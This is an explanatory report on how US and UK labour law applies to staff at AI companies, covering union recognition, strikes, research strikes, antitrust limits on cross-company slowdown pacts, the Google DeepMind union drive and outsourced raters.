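The US Supreme Court moved towards Stewart's view in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A New York cleaning company wanted a Brooklyn nursing home to raise its weekly fee from $250 back to $500. When that failed, the company ended the contract and dismissed its 35 or so workers there, four months after they had voted for a union. Seven of the nine justices held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract. They wrote that an employer has to negotiate over a business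 decision that threatens jobs only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. They added that Congress had never expected a union to become "an equal partner in the running of the business enterprise". They also named product type and design among the choices that affect employment only indirectly.

AI staff therefore have little hope of making a US employer bargain over a military contract or a release date. The cleaners had no right to negotiate over whether their employer kept a customer, even though they were going to lose their jobs. Engineers who object to a customer have a weaker case, because most of them will keep their jobs whatever the company decides.

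The cleaning company did have to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay and transfers to other sites. If an AI company signed a military contract, its union could probably insist on discussing who would have to apply for a security clearance, whether staff could move to other work, and how managers would treat those who asked to move. The company could still go ahead with the contract, but these talks might give staff some protection and make it harder for the company to withhold information from them.

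### How a British union wins recognition

British law has a detailed procedure for winning recognition but requires employers to negotiate over fewer subjects. Suppose a union wants to represent 1,000 staff at a British AI company. It first writes to the company to request recognition and define the bargaining unit. The company has 10 working days to reply. If it is willing to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days to do so. If it refuses or ignores the letter, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal. A three-person panel handles each case, including one member who has represented employers and one who has represented workers.

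*Statutory Recognition*, the official guide to applications since 30 October 2026, lists the tests for accepting a case. The union must be independent of the employer, the employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the unit, or 100 people in this example, must already belong to the union. An organiser at Meta, which has about 5,000 staff in Britain, said in June that recognition required 500 sign-ups. That figure probably comes from the 10% test, but reaching it would only let the union apply for recognition.

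A rival union can block the application. If two unions apply separately for overlapping units and each has 10% of the staff in its unit, the CAC must reject both. This could become a problem at Meta, where United Tech and Allied Workers was recruiting in June and another union, Prospect, has since gained access to the staff. The two unions could avoid it by applying together, if they showed that they would cooperate. An employer's existing agreement with another union can also block an application, even if the agreement covers only one worker in the unit.

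The union and the employer next try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the CAC decides, giving priority to whether the unit is compatible with effective management. It also tries to avoid small, fragmented units. A union that is popular among researchers might therefore ask for a research-only unit and be given one that also includes sales and office staff. This risk seems moderate, because the CAC accepted the union's proposal in nine of the 13 units it decided in the year to March 2026, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

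If more than half of the unit belongs to the union, the CAC normally grants recognition without a vote. It can still call a ballot if that would be good for industrial relations or if there is credible evidence that many members do not want the union to bargain for them. Without majority membership, the CAC must hold a ballot, and the union needs more than half of the votes cast. If 300 of the 1,000 staff vote, 151 votes are enough. Until April 2026, the union would have needed at least 400.

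Applying too early is risky because once the CAC has accepted an application, the union generally has to wait three years before applying again for the same unit, even if it withdraws. Many cases never reach a vote. In the year to March 2026, the CAC received 76 applications for recognition and held 11 ballots, while 16 unions won recognition without a ballot and 19 cases ended in voluntary agreements.

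A union that wins through this procedure gains the right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else the employer agrees to discuss. If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, the CAC sets a method that a court can enforce, and the employer must then also consult the union about staff training. The employer does not have to accept any particular demand. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, though a union might still embarrass Google or lead it to slow its British investment. The threat of lost investment could also make some staff hesitate to join.

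### What the Employment Rights Act has changed

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to win recognition and to strike, but some important parts are not yet in force. The table draws mainly on guidance from Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, and on the government's *Trade union law*.

| Rule | Before the Act | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed to apply for recognition | 10% membership and a likely majority in favour | 10% membership only, since April |
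| Recognition ballot | Majority of votes, and at least 40% of the unit in favour | Majority of votes, since April |
| Staff hired after the union applies | Could count towards the unit | The CAC can exclude them, since October |
| Access to staff for unions without recognition | No general right | Physical and digital access, since October |
| Notice of a strike | Usually 14 days | 10 days, since February |
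| How long a strike vote lasts | 6 months | 12 months, for ballots opened since 18 February |
| Protection from dismissal for lawful strikes | Roughly the first 12 weeks | The whole strike, if it began on or after 18 February |
| Turnout needed in a strike ballot | 50% of members entitled to vote | Still 50% |

The rule on new hires prevents an employer from diluting a union's support by hiring more staff during the case. The access rules have already affected AI companies. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* reports that Prospect can now hold sessions at Google's London offices and contact staff online. Google said it made the agreement in order to comply with the new law. Prospect can recruit members there, but it does not yet bargain for anyone at Google.

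Ministers can also lower the membership test from 10% to as little as 2%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026). They have not done so. At the AI company with 1,000 staff, a 2% test would require 20 members instead of 100, but the union would still need a majority of members or votes to win. The Act would also abolish the turnout rule for strike ballots, but the TUC, Britain's federation of unions, says the repeal has no start date.

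### Striking in the United States

The American law that protects staff who act together also covers most strikes over working conditions, with or without a union. But if the strikers want better terms, the company can hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers keep a right to return when a suitable vacancy appears, but that could take a long time. People who strike over their employer's breach of labour law, such as a refusal to bargain, can however reclaim their jobs even if the company has filled them. Permanent replacement is a much smaller threat to scarce AI researchers than to support staff.

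Recognition makes some strikes harder. A recognised union can strike over pay or workload once negotiations fail, but if it strikes to force the company to accept an ethics board, it violates its duty to bargain and the strikers risk being fired. Most American union contracts also ban strikes during their term, so staff who signed a three-year deal in January could not lawfully strike over a release in June. An informal group has neither restriction, though its members can still lose their jobs if the strike is only about the product. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI staff will organise without seeking formal recognition.

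US law also restricts secondary action, which is pressure on companies other than the employer. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against a union that had picketed local companies during a dispute with the insurer Safeco, whose policies were most of what those companies sold. Customers could hardly avoid Safeco without avoiding the companies altogether, so a successful picket would have forced the companies to drop Safeco or risk ruin. A union at an AI developer could face the same problem if it picketed a start-up whose only product ran on the developer's model.

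### Striking in Britain

Strikes in Britain usually breach the strikers' employment contracts, and an employer could sue the union for organising one. The law protects the union from this if the strike is part of a trade dispute and the union has followed the rules on ballots and notice. Otherwise, the company can ask a court to stop the strike. A union can hold a ballot even if the employer does not recognise it, but staff who strike without any union's backing have very little protection from dismissal. Americans without a union are better protected in this respect.

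The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that is "wholly or mainly" about listed matters, including terms of employment, dismissals, discipline, the allocation of work and union recognition. Because this list goes well beyond pay, hours and holidays, a British union can lawfully strike over some demands that its employer has no duty to negotiate.

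In 1977, several BBC technicians threatened not to transmit the football Cup Final by a satellite that South African viewers could receive, because their union opposed apartheid. In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute. But the senior judge, Lord Denning, suggested that the union could have asked the BBC for a contract term excusing its members from broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused to agree or negotiate, he said, "that might be a trade dispute".

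Denning's suggestion is encouraging for AI staff who want a right to refuse military projects, since they could ask for a similar term. But he was speaking about a hypothetical case, and Parliament tightened the definition in 1982 by adding the words "wholly or mainly". The following year the courts considered a dispute in which British Telecom engineers had refused to connect Mercury, a private telephone company, to the network. Their union said that competition threatened its members' jobs. According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the Court of Appeal read the union's letters and other documents and concluded that the union probably could not show that the cause was fear of redundancy rather than opposition to government policy. An AI union that had spent a year campaigning against a war might have similar trouble convincing a judge that its dispute was mainly about job duties.

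Teachers had more success in 2003. They had refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had excluded and then readmitted on appeal. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument that a trade dispute had to be about general rules rather than a particular instruction. According to *P v NASUWT*, by the union law firm Thompsons, the judges said that a dispute about "what the workers are obliged to do" is a dispute about terms of employment. Engineers who refuse to adapt a model for a drone could use the judges' reasoning, but it would be much weaker for colleagues who never work on the drone project and want the company to cancel it.

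British staff can strike over events abroad, such as the signing of a contract, only if the outcome is likely to affect them in one of the ways on the statutory list. A Pentagon contract that changed the duties of London engineers might qualify, while one involving only California staff probably would not. British law also bars nearly all secondary action, so staff at OpenAI's London office could not lawfully strike just to support workers at Google. In *Dimbleby and Sons v National Union of Journalists* (1984), the courts stopped a strike by journalists at one company, which their union had called to hurt a printing firm it was in dispute with.

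A strike to demand an AI law or a change in defence policy would also fall outside the definition, because the dispute would be with the government. American strikers would probably have no protection either.

Even a lawful British strike takes time to arrange. If the union at an AI company has 300 members, at least 150 must vote, and more must vote yes than no. The union must give the company at least seven days' notice of the ballot and ten days' notice of the strike. Google signed its classified Pentagon deal on the day its staff sent their letter of objection, so a union that started preparing a strike when the letter went out could not have gone on strike before the deal was signed. But a strike vote now lasts for a year, so a union could win a vote to strike over a right to refuse work and then wait for a suitable moment to act.

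### Is a research strike legal?

Staff at Google DeepMind have proposed a research strike, in which employees stay on the job but withhold work that would improve the company's main AI products. This seems easier on staff than a full strike, because they expect to keep their salaries and can continue research they consider harmless.

US law gives workers less protection for refusing part of their work than for walking out. Labour boards and courts regard such a refusal as a partial strike, in which workers try to choose their own duties while the employer keeps paying them. In a 1950 case, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a lumber company was entitled to fire several men who had deliberately slowed down after a pay cut. The law would have protected them if they had stopped work completely. American researchers who openly refused to improve a model while continuing their other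 work could therefore lose their jobs, even if their grievance was about pay.

A company might find it hard to prove that a particular researcher was holding back, because good ideas are unpredictable. But a research strike needs publicity to put pressure on managers, and announcing it would give them much of the evidence they needed.

British law is more favourable, because unions can organise "action short of a strike" under the same protection as a full strike. The teachers in the 2003 case refused to teach one pupil but kept teaching everyone else. An earlier ruling in their case, summarised in *P v National Association of School Masters/Union of Women Teachers*, treated this refusal as industrial action. Their union had held a ballot, and all 26 votes were in favour. The researchers' union would also need members to vote for this kind of action in a ballot, and the dispute would have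 to be mainly about something on the statutory list.

Recognition is on the list, so a research strike to win it would have a stronger legal basis than one to stop a sale to an army. The employer could still argue that the union wanted recognition mainly to stop the sale. A court would then have to decide what the dispute was really about, as one did in the telephone engineers' case.

The researchers might also lose more pay than they expect. In 1989 the Court of Appeal let a London council withhold all the pay of a housing officer who, for about five weeks, refused to answer councillors' enquiries but did the rest of the job. Since October 2026, employers have been barred from penalising people for taking part in lawful industrial action, but Morgan Lewis' *UK Advances Trade Union Balloting Reforms* (2026) says they can still withhold pay during strikes. A union could argue that withholding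 a full salary over a partial refusal is a penalty, but the courts might disagree.

### Could staff at rival companies agree to slow down?

Executives say they cannot agree with one another to slow AI development without risking an antitrust case. Astral Codex Ten suggests that their employees might be able to make the agreement for them. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, because Anthropic would otherwise do so first. The researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if their company built such a model. If both groups promised not to build one, neither company would have to fear that the other would do so first.

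American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but Congress declared in 1914 that human labour "is not a commodity". Since then workers have been able to join together and withhold their labour without breaking antitrust law, as long as they pursue their own interests as workers and do not combine with businesses. A second exemption covers agreements between unions and employers about working conditions. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in a case discussed in *Fibreboard*, where truck drivers had negotiated a minimum rent to be paid to drivers who supplied their own vehicles. The Court held that a state could not use its antitrust law to block the deal, because the rent protected the drivers' wages.

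The pact between OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff would be most likely to qualify for the exemption if no executives were involved and the staff were defending their own interests, such as jobs that the new model might automate. If they aimed only to protect the public, it is much less certain that a court would consider it a labour dispute. Losing the exemption would not automatically make the pact illegal, since someone would still have to show that it unreasonably restrained competition.

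If the chief executives privately encouraged the pact, it would probably lose its protection, because the companies would be using their staff to make an agreement they could not make themselves. Astral Codex Ten accepts that its example is legally borderline and would look worse as a "nod-and-wink deal". A union can also lose the exemption by agreeing with one employer on terms to impose on that employer's competitors. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a miners' union had no exemption if it had agreed with large coal companies to force their wage rates on smaller ones.

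In another 1965 case, the Court let a Chicago butchers' union keep a contract that stopped shops from selling fresh meat after six in the evening. The contract restricted what customers could buy, but it was exempt because it was closely tied to the butchers' working hours. By analogy, unions at two AI companies might be able to limit the hours their members spend supervising AI agents, even if that slowed research. A limit on the computing power each company could use would be much harder to present as a working condition.

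According to Astral Codex Ten, the penalties for violating antitrust law would probably be weak, and human-level AI might arrive before a court case ended. This may understate the risk, since companies that win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, and a delay to a frontier model could cost billions. Asking the government to coordinate a slowdown, as staff did in the July letter, is much safer because antitrust law generally does not apply to appeals to government.

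An antitrust exemption would not protect the staff from being fired. The plan would not necessarily count as secondary action, because each group would be striking against its own employer. But American labour law would usually not protect a strike over a model's design, and British law would protect one only if it were mainly about the researchers' duties.

### Which demands must an employer discuss?

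The table applies these rules to five demands that AI staff have made or might make. The US column assumes a recognised union. No court has ruled on most of these questions for an AI company, so several answers are predictions.

| Demand | Must a US employer bargain? | Is it covered by UK statutory recognition? | Could UK staff lawfully strike over it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board with power over contracts | No | No | Probably not |
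| Right to refuse projects | Probably, as a rule about duties and discipline | No | Probably, if they ask for it as a term of employment |
| Notice of military uses | Probably not, except where it affects their duties | No | Uncertain |
| More safety testers | Yes on workload, no on how safe the model should be | Only where it affects hours | Yes, if mainly about workload |
| Layoffs caused by automation | Yes on the effects, uncertain on the decision | No, but other laws require consultation | Yes |

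The right to refuse projects is the most promising demand about what AI is used for. A US company would argue that this right amounts to a veto over its products. The union could weaken that argument by asking only that managers reassign objectors without punishing them, which is much closer to an ordinary disciplinary rule. A clause that let every engineer refuse a project would probably meet more legal resistance.

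A union's demand to know about military uses is more likely to succeed if it is tied to the staff's own work. Recognised unions in both countries can obtain some information they need for bargaining, but a British union that bargains only over pay, hours and holidays would struggle to justify asking for a list of military customers. A union that had won engineers the right to refuse projects could make a stronger case, because they would need to know what a project was for before deciding whether to refuse it.

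It is less clear whether a company must bargain over a decision to replace staff with AI. Staff could compare themselves with Fibreboard's maintenance workers, since the same work would continue after they left. The company would reply that replacing people with AI requires a large investment and changes how the business operates, while Fibreboard's switch to a contractor did neither. Either way, the company would have to discuss severance and transfers. In Britain, a separate law requires employers to consult representatives before making 20 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days. Since April 2026, employers that fail to consult can owe each worker up to 180 days' pay, according to Acas.

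Employers in both countries can agree to discuss much more than the law requires. DeepMind's management is right that it has no duty to negotiate over military contracts, but it can choose to. A company might agree to an ethics board in return for a modest pay settlement, or because it fears losing researchers. American unions can encourage this by rejecting pay offers until the company volunteers something better, as long as they never make an ethics board a condition of signing.

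The wording of a voluntary agreement matters more in Britain, where courts presume that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it says in writing that it is. If the company created an ethics board under an agreement without that statement, it could abolish the board without breaking an enforceable promise. A right to refuse projects would be safer in each employee's own contract. Lord Denning suggested that the BBC's technicians should ask for such a right in their contracts.

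## What has the union drive at Google DeepMind achieved?

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have come closer than anyone else to winning a recognised union at a frontier AI developer. After nearly two years of organising, they have had talks with the company and have a legal application pending. They have not won recognition, and Google has not given up any of the military contracts they object to.

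### From petitions to a union

The drive began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Khalili's (2026) *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start*. One employee told Khalili that the old principles were a big part of why they joined DeepMind. By April, about 300 London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025).

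A software developer told The National that staff had also submitted two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and that the company ignored both. When staff raised the matter at town halls (meetings where employees can question their leaders), the developer said, the corporate communications team gave "non-answers". Another employee said leaders had repeatedly told staff that DeepMind's work was used only for administrative purposes. The employee thought this made little difference, because even administrative help would make what they called a genocide in Gaza cheaper and faster.

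Sofia Liguori, a researcher who later resigned publicly, got involved in the union effort through a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026, with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". The day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Because she was only one person and worked on electricity grids, her stoppage is unlikely to have worried Google. She later concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike that year.

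The organisers have mostly stayed anonymous. Two of them told Steinhorn they were partly inspired by a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no leaders. Anonymity makes it harder for a company to end a campaign by firing one or two people, as Polaroid did. But it also means undecided colleagues may not know who is asking for their vote.

In an earlier campaign, Unite, a large British union, and the CWU's technology branch sought recognition for Google's whole British workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures, and does not mention military work. In Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, the two unions asked staff to support bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. They promised that Google would never see who had signed.

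In November 2025, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) published its decision on a joint application by the two unions (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). The application evidently did not lead to recognition, because DeepMind said six months later that Google UK had no recognised union. The earlier campaign had asked for exactly what the law lets a recognised union negotiate, whereas the DeepMind organisers have recruited people over military contracts, which the law barely covers.

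### A vote of members, and four demands

In early May 2026 the CWU announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed a bid for recognition. Only union members took part, although some headlines described this as a vote to unionise. DeepMind pointed out that there had been no such vote among its staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

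The percentage is hard to interpret because the union did not say how many people voted. About 40 voters would be enough for a result that rounds to 98%. If all 300 people who were trying to join in 2025 had become members and voted, 98% of them would be a quarter or more of the London staff. The vote showed that members were united, but union members can be expected to want their union recognised.

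The workers' request for recognition of the CWU and Unite as their joint representatives became public on 5 May. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, and gave the company 10 working days to respond. He said he hoped the legal procedure would "not prove necessary".

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists what the workers wanted:

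- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds

Some of these demands would require much bigger changes from Google than others. Ending all military use would mean leaving the Pentagon agreement it had signed a week earlier and breaking a contract with Israel that was written to prevent Google from ending such use. If employees had a right to refuse projects, both contracts could continue as long as Google could find other people to do the work. Steinhorn's sources still wanted that right in December, especially for technology that would let armed forces automate killing without limits.

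One researcher hoped for a broader role for staff, telling Nolan that a seat in the ethics review, in deployment decisions "or even on the Alphabet board" could restore the leverage they had lost since Project Maven. The researcher did not think staff had ever had much direct power over projects, but thought they had succeeded by pointing out a problem and making a controversial project too damaging for the company to continue.

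DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering protests and a research strike, though nobody appears to have carried one out so far.

### Google's refusal and the Acas talks

Google refused to recognise the unions in a letter dated 19 May, probably the deadline for its reply. It declined to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" but offered to meet the unions through the conciliation service Acas. A spokesperson called this "a standard next step" and said Google values direct dialogue with its employees (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

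Both sides gained something from the offer of talks. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented the talks as a historic first and predicted a formal ballot "in the coming months". The talks also postponed the legal process, which benefited Google. The 20 working days for such talks would have ended in mid-June unless both sides extended them, but the first meeting the press reported was on 1 July.

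At that meeting, the union officers and DeepMind employees met human resources representatives but none of DeepMind's senior leaders. Chadfield told Khalili that talks without senior managers were "just a time-wasting exercise" and that negotiations had stalled. A DeepMind spokesperson denied this, saying that the right people had attended, that the first step was to define whom the unions wanted to represent, and that both sides had agreed how to do so.

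Both accounts could be accurate. Companies normally send human resources staff to discuss the boundaries of a bargaining unit, and that discussion does have to come first. But human resources staff have no power over Google's military contracts, so employees who had waited over a year to discuss those contracts with someone in charge had reason to feel brushed off.

An employee at the meeting read out a letter from colleagues. People with knowledge of the meeting told Khalili that the human resources representatives interrupted twice. The letter accused Google of closing or altering internal chat channels and of preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. It also said human resources had reprimanded people who sought ways around the restrictions. DeepMind answered only in general terms, saying employees had other channels for their views. If the allegations are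 true, one early effect of the drive was to make it harder for staff to talk to each other.

Further meetings did not satisfy the unions. On 12 November they applied to the CAC, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Chadfield said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith from the start.

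The unions may also have had a tactical reason to wait until November, because the rule against diluting their support with new hires took effect only in October.

### Is there going to be a ballot?

A ballot will probably take place, but nobody had announced a date by the beginning of December. On 12 November the organisers told colleagues by email that they expected one in the coming months. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would vote soon, but did not give a date or mention a CAC order. The CAC first has to accept the application, and the bargaining unit has not been settled.

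The CWU went through the same process at a much smaller workplace, an Apple shop in Cambridge, where it applied for recognition in May 2025. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared on 1 June 2026 that the union was not entitled to recognition. If the DeepMind case takes as long, the staff will not have a result until late November 2027.

It is also unclear who would vote. Steinhorn describes an office of 1,200 people, all of whom the union would represent. In May the CWU referred to "over 1,000 workers", and WIRED put the number at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. The larger figure may be for the whole office and the smaller one for the group in the application, but none of the reports confirms this.

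The difference could matter more than 200 votes would suggest. A unit of product-focused staff might leave out people who use AI to forecast the weather or manage power grids, as Liguori did. It would include the people who improve Gemini, and a research strike would depend on them. They might have the most leverage over the company but also be the most reluctant to disrupt work on its main product.

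The organisers' emphasis on a ballot suggests that they have not yet signed up a majority of staff, since a union that can show majority membership can normally win recognition without a vote. They hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote, and that most of those will vote yes. If 600 people vote, 301 yes votes would win, which is about the number who were trying to join the CWU in 2025.

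The union's 300 supporters at DeepMind could easily lose a recognition vote if turnout were high. In November 2026, 93.2% of the British staff of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted on recognition. They rejected the union by 75.3% to 24.7%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). At that turnout, about 1,118 of DeepMind's 1,200 staff would vote, and the union would lose by a similar margin if only its 300 supporters backed it.

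The comparison with Rockstar is imperfect because its ballot took place during the launch of Grand Theft Auto VI, when many staff may have felt loyal to the company, and a year after Rockstar had dismissed 31 union members. But Rockstar's union also had hundreds of committed supporters, and most of their colleagues still voted against it.

### Staff who do not want a union

Google says it has listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". The opponents have said very little in public, so it is hard to tell how many there are or what they object to. Union supporters talk to journalists because publicity helps them, but employees who are content with things as they are have less need to, since they can simply vote no.

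During the earlier campaign at Google UK, Unite published answers to questions from staff, which give some idea of their doubts. Staff asked whether everyone in the same role would be paid the same, whether signing the petition could get them laid off, and whether the union would expect them to strike and lose pay. They also asked what a union would add to the staff forum Google already had, and whether bargaining over pay, hours and holidays was too limited to be worth having.

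That last question is awkward for the DeepMind organisers. Management first argued that unions were undemocratic, according to employees who spoke to Steinhorn. It now argues that staff cannot negotiate over contracts and technologies, which is a much better argument because it roughly matches the law. A well-paid researcher who cares only about Gaza might reasonably wonder what the vote would achieve.

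Others may disagree with the demands themselves. Someone who believes democracies need military AI could want a union for protection against layoffs but not one that campaigns to end Google's work for the Pentagon. In their email, the organisers tried to cover both aims by asking for collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

### Prospect's way in

Another union, Prospect, has gained access to Google's offices without making any demands about military work. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* on 2 November that Google would let Prospect recruit staff at British offices including King's Cross in London.

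The agreement covers employees of Google UK. Google has about 7,000 staff in Britain, including DeepMind's, so nearly 6,000 of them work outside the office where the CWU and Unite are seeking recognition. If Prospect also recruits at DeepMind, the unions could compete for the same people.

Prospect had already announced a similar agreement with Meta in September. ITPro reports that Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, called the Google agreement a sign that relations with unions were "the new normal" in technology. This seems premature, since Google was complying with a new law and said it wanted to preserve direct dialogue with its staff. The Meta agreement is slightly better evidence of a change in attitude, because Meta made it before the right of access took effect on 30 October. Even so, Meta presumably knew the law was coming.

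Prospect is at an earlier stage than the DeepMind drive and would have to recruit many more people before it could apply for recognition. Its list of issues includes AI deployment, along with pay, flexible working and workplace culture. A union that starts with pay may find it easier to win over most of an office, but it may also have less reason to use its leverage to influence what the company sells.

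### Has Google conceded anything?

Google has not accepted any of the four demands. In July Chadfield said that the company had come to the talks "with no concessions whatsoever", and nothing since then suggests otherwise. The drive did lead to the talks, since Google would not have gone to Acas without a request for recognition. But the talks did not change a decision about AI, so they fail the first part of the strict test of influence.

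The change most likely to be a concession is Google's retreat from its lifetime ban on criticising the company, which Liguori and Andreas Kirsch had made public. International Business Times UK notes that the retreat was partial even for new employees, who still may not disparage Google while they work there.

The union's contribution was indirect at most, and it concerned a condition of employment rather than a decision about AI. Removing the ban was not among the demands in May, and Liguori and Kirsch exposed the ban as individuals who had already left. However, Liguori had spent about a year organising before she resigned, and she might have left sooner and more quietly if she had not found the union effort.

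The disclosure seems to have helped the union drive more than the drive contributed to the disclosure. Employees told Steinhorn that management has been "timid" about opposing the union since the bad publicity. This may help the organisers win a ballot, though union supporters may misjudge how frightened their employer is.

The drive could also have influenced Google by making managers afraid to provoke staff, but there is fairly good evidence that any such fear was weak. The press reported in April 2025 that hundreds of DeepMind staff wanted to unionise over military work, and a year later Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

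### What a win or a loss would change

If the unions at DeepMind win without reaching an agreement with Google, the law will require the company to negotiate with them over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its work for the Pentagon. Rockstar's managers agreed to a union vote after four months of meetings with the union. A victory there would also have let the union bargain over bonuses and pensions, and given it a right to be consulted about layoffs and the introduction of AI.

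Recognition would still help them in practice. Union officers would meet managers regularly and could raise the right to refuse projects whenever they negotiated over something else. Google might eventually accept a limited version that only protected objectors from punishment, because this would be a small concession and might stop a few valuable people from resigning. An independent ethics body is much less likely. A union in London would have almost no chance of ending the Pentagon contract, because staff at DeepMind's other offices, about a dozen across North America and Europe, could take over some of the work.

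A victory might matter more at other companies. The organisers hope that staff at the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their methods. One organiser told Steinhorn that American AI workers care more about the risk that AI will destroy humanity than about military contracts, and that this concern might be enough to start a separate union movement. The same organiser said that some Anthropic employees are interested in unionising, but that many trust their chief executive too much to see the need.

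If the unions lose, they must wait three years to apply again, and by then the researchers may be easier to replace. Google could also say that most of its staff prefer to deal with it directly, as Rockstar did within hours of its own result.

A heavy defeat would also show Google's managers how few people support the campaign. Managers now have to guess how many would join a research strike. The CWU could still organise one for its members after losing, but managers would fear it much less if three-quarters of the office had just voted against the union.

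## How do contract and support workers organise, and does it change AI systems?

Contract workers have formed unions, gone on strike and sued, and some have won better pay, but none of their campaigns has clearly changed an AI product. The people who check and correct Gemini's answers mostly cannot negotiate with the company that decides what Gemini does, because another company employs them. DeepMind's staff will negotiate with that company if they win union recognition.

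### Who employs the people behind a chatbot?

Google pays GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned engineering company, to supply raters who judge the quality of the answers its products give. GlobalLogic hires some raters itself and others through smaller staffing firms. According to Outlook Business, its "generalist raters" checked search results for years. In 2023 GlobalLogic added "super raters", including writers and teachers, who review and rewrite Gemini's answers and the AI summaries shown with Google's search results.

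Each company in such a chain needs to cover its own costs. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for workers in Kenya to label violent and sexual text. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama said the fee also had to cover managers, offices and other expenses. OpenAI could easily have afforded another dollar an hour, but the workers had to ask Sama for it, and Sama had already agreed its price with OpenAI.

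Other support work follows the same pattern. Meta has used Sama and other suppliers to employ content moderators, who decide which posts break a platform's rules. Accenture employed people who wrote material for Google's help pages. The customer typically provides the instructions, software and targets, while the supplier hires, pays and dismisses the workers. The customer can therefore end the contract without firing anyone itself.

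Some direct employees now do similar work. In 2026 Meta moved thousands of staff to AI teams, and some told Bansal that their new jobs involved data labelling. One asked on an internal chat whether they could swap places with someone being laid off. These employees can at least complain to the company that trains the model.

### The YouTube Music case

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board can treat two companies as joint employers of the same workers if both control essential conditions such as pay, hours, hiring and supervision. Each company must then bargain with the workers' union over the conditions it controls. Under a rule the Board adopted in 2020, this control must be direct and substantial. A customer that only sets a quality standard in a contract would probably not qualify, but one that supervises the supplier's staff every day might. The Board tried to widen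 the rule in 2023, but a Texas court struck down the new version before it took effect.

About 40 contractors in Austin, Texas, tested the 2020 rule. The consultancy Cognizant employed them to work on Google's YouTube Music. In early 2023 they went on strike over an order to return to the office. In March a Board official decided that Google and Cognizant were joint employers, and in April the workers voted 41–0 for a union. Google refused to bargain, saying Cognizant was their only employer. In January 2024 the Board ruled the refusal illegal.

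The workers lost their jobs a month later, and learned of it while one of them was asking Austin's city council for support. Google said its contract with Cognizant had simply expired. In 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the Board's order as moot because the contract had ended, so it never decided whether Google had been an employer.

The YouTube Music workers won their vote and their case at the Board, but they never got Google to negotiate. Contractors on Google Help also voted to unionise and won a ruling that Alphabet had enough control over their work (Fortune, 2025). Such rulings take a long time to enforce because a complaint can go from a regional official to an agency judge, then to the Board and then to a federal appeals court (Fortune, 2023). A supply contract can easily expire before the final decision.

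Joint employment also helps workers less than it might seem to. It would have required Google to discuss the working conditions it controlled, but not to keep buying work from Cognizant. The cleaners at the Brooklyn nursing home had a similar problem.

Google Maps contractors got a quicker result in 2022 by threatening to strike. More than 200 of them worked for Cognizant and had orders to return to the office on 6 June. CNET's *Google Reportedly Backs Down on Office Demands as Contractors Threaten to Strike* cites their union as saying they won a 90-day extension three hours after telling managers they would strike. Managers could grant this easily and immediately, and it only postponed the return.

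### The raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract in May 2025, according to The Nation (2025). Their main pay complaint was that people doing the same job earned very different amounts. According to Gulf News' *Google mass layoff*, Ricardo Levario, a former teacher and one of the first super raters, said GlobalLogic paid raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while raters from other staffing firms got $18 to $22.

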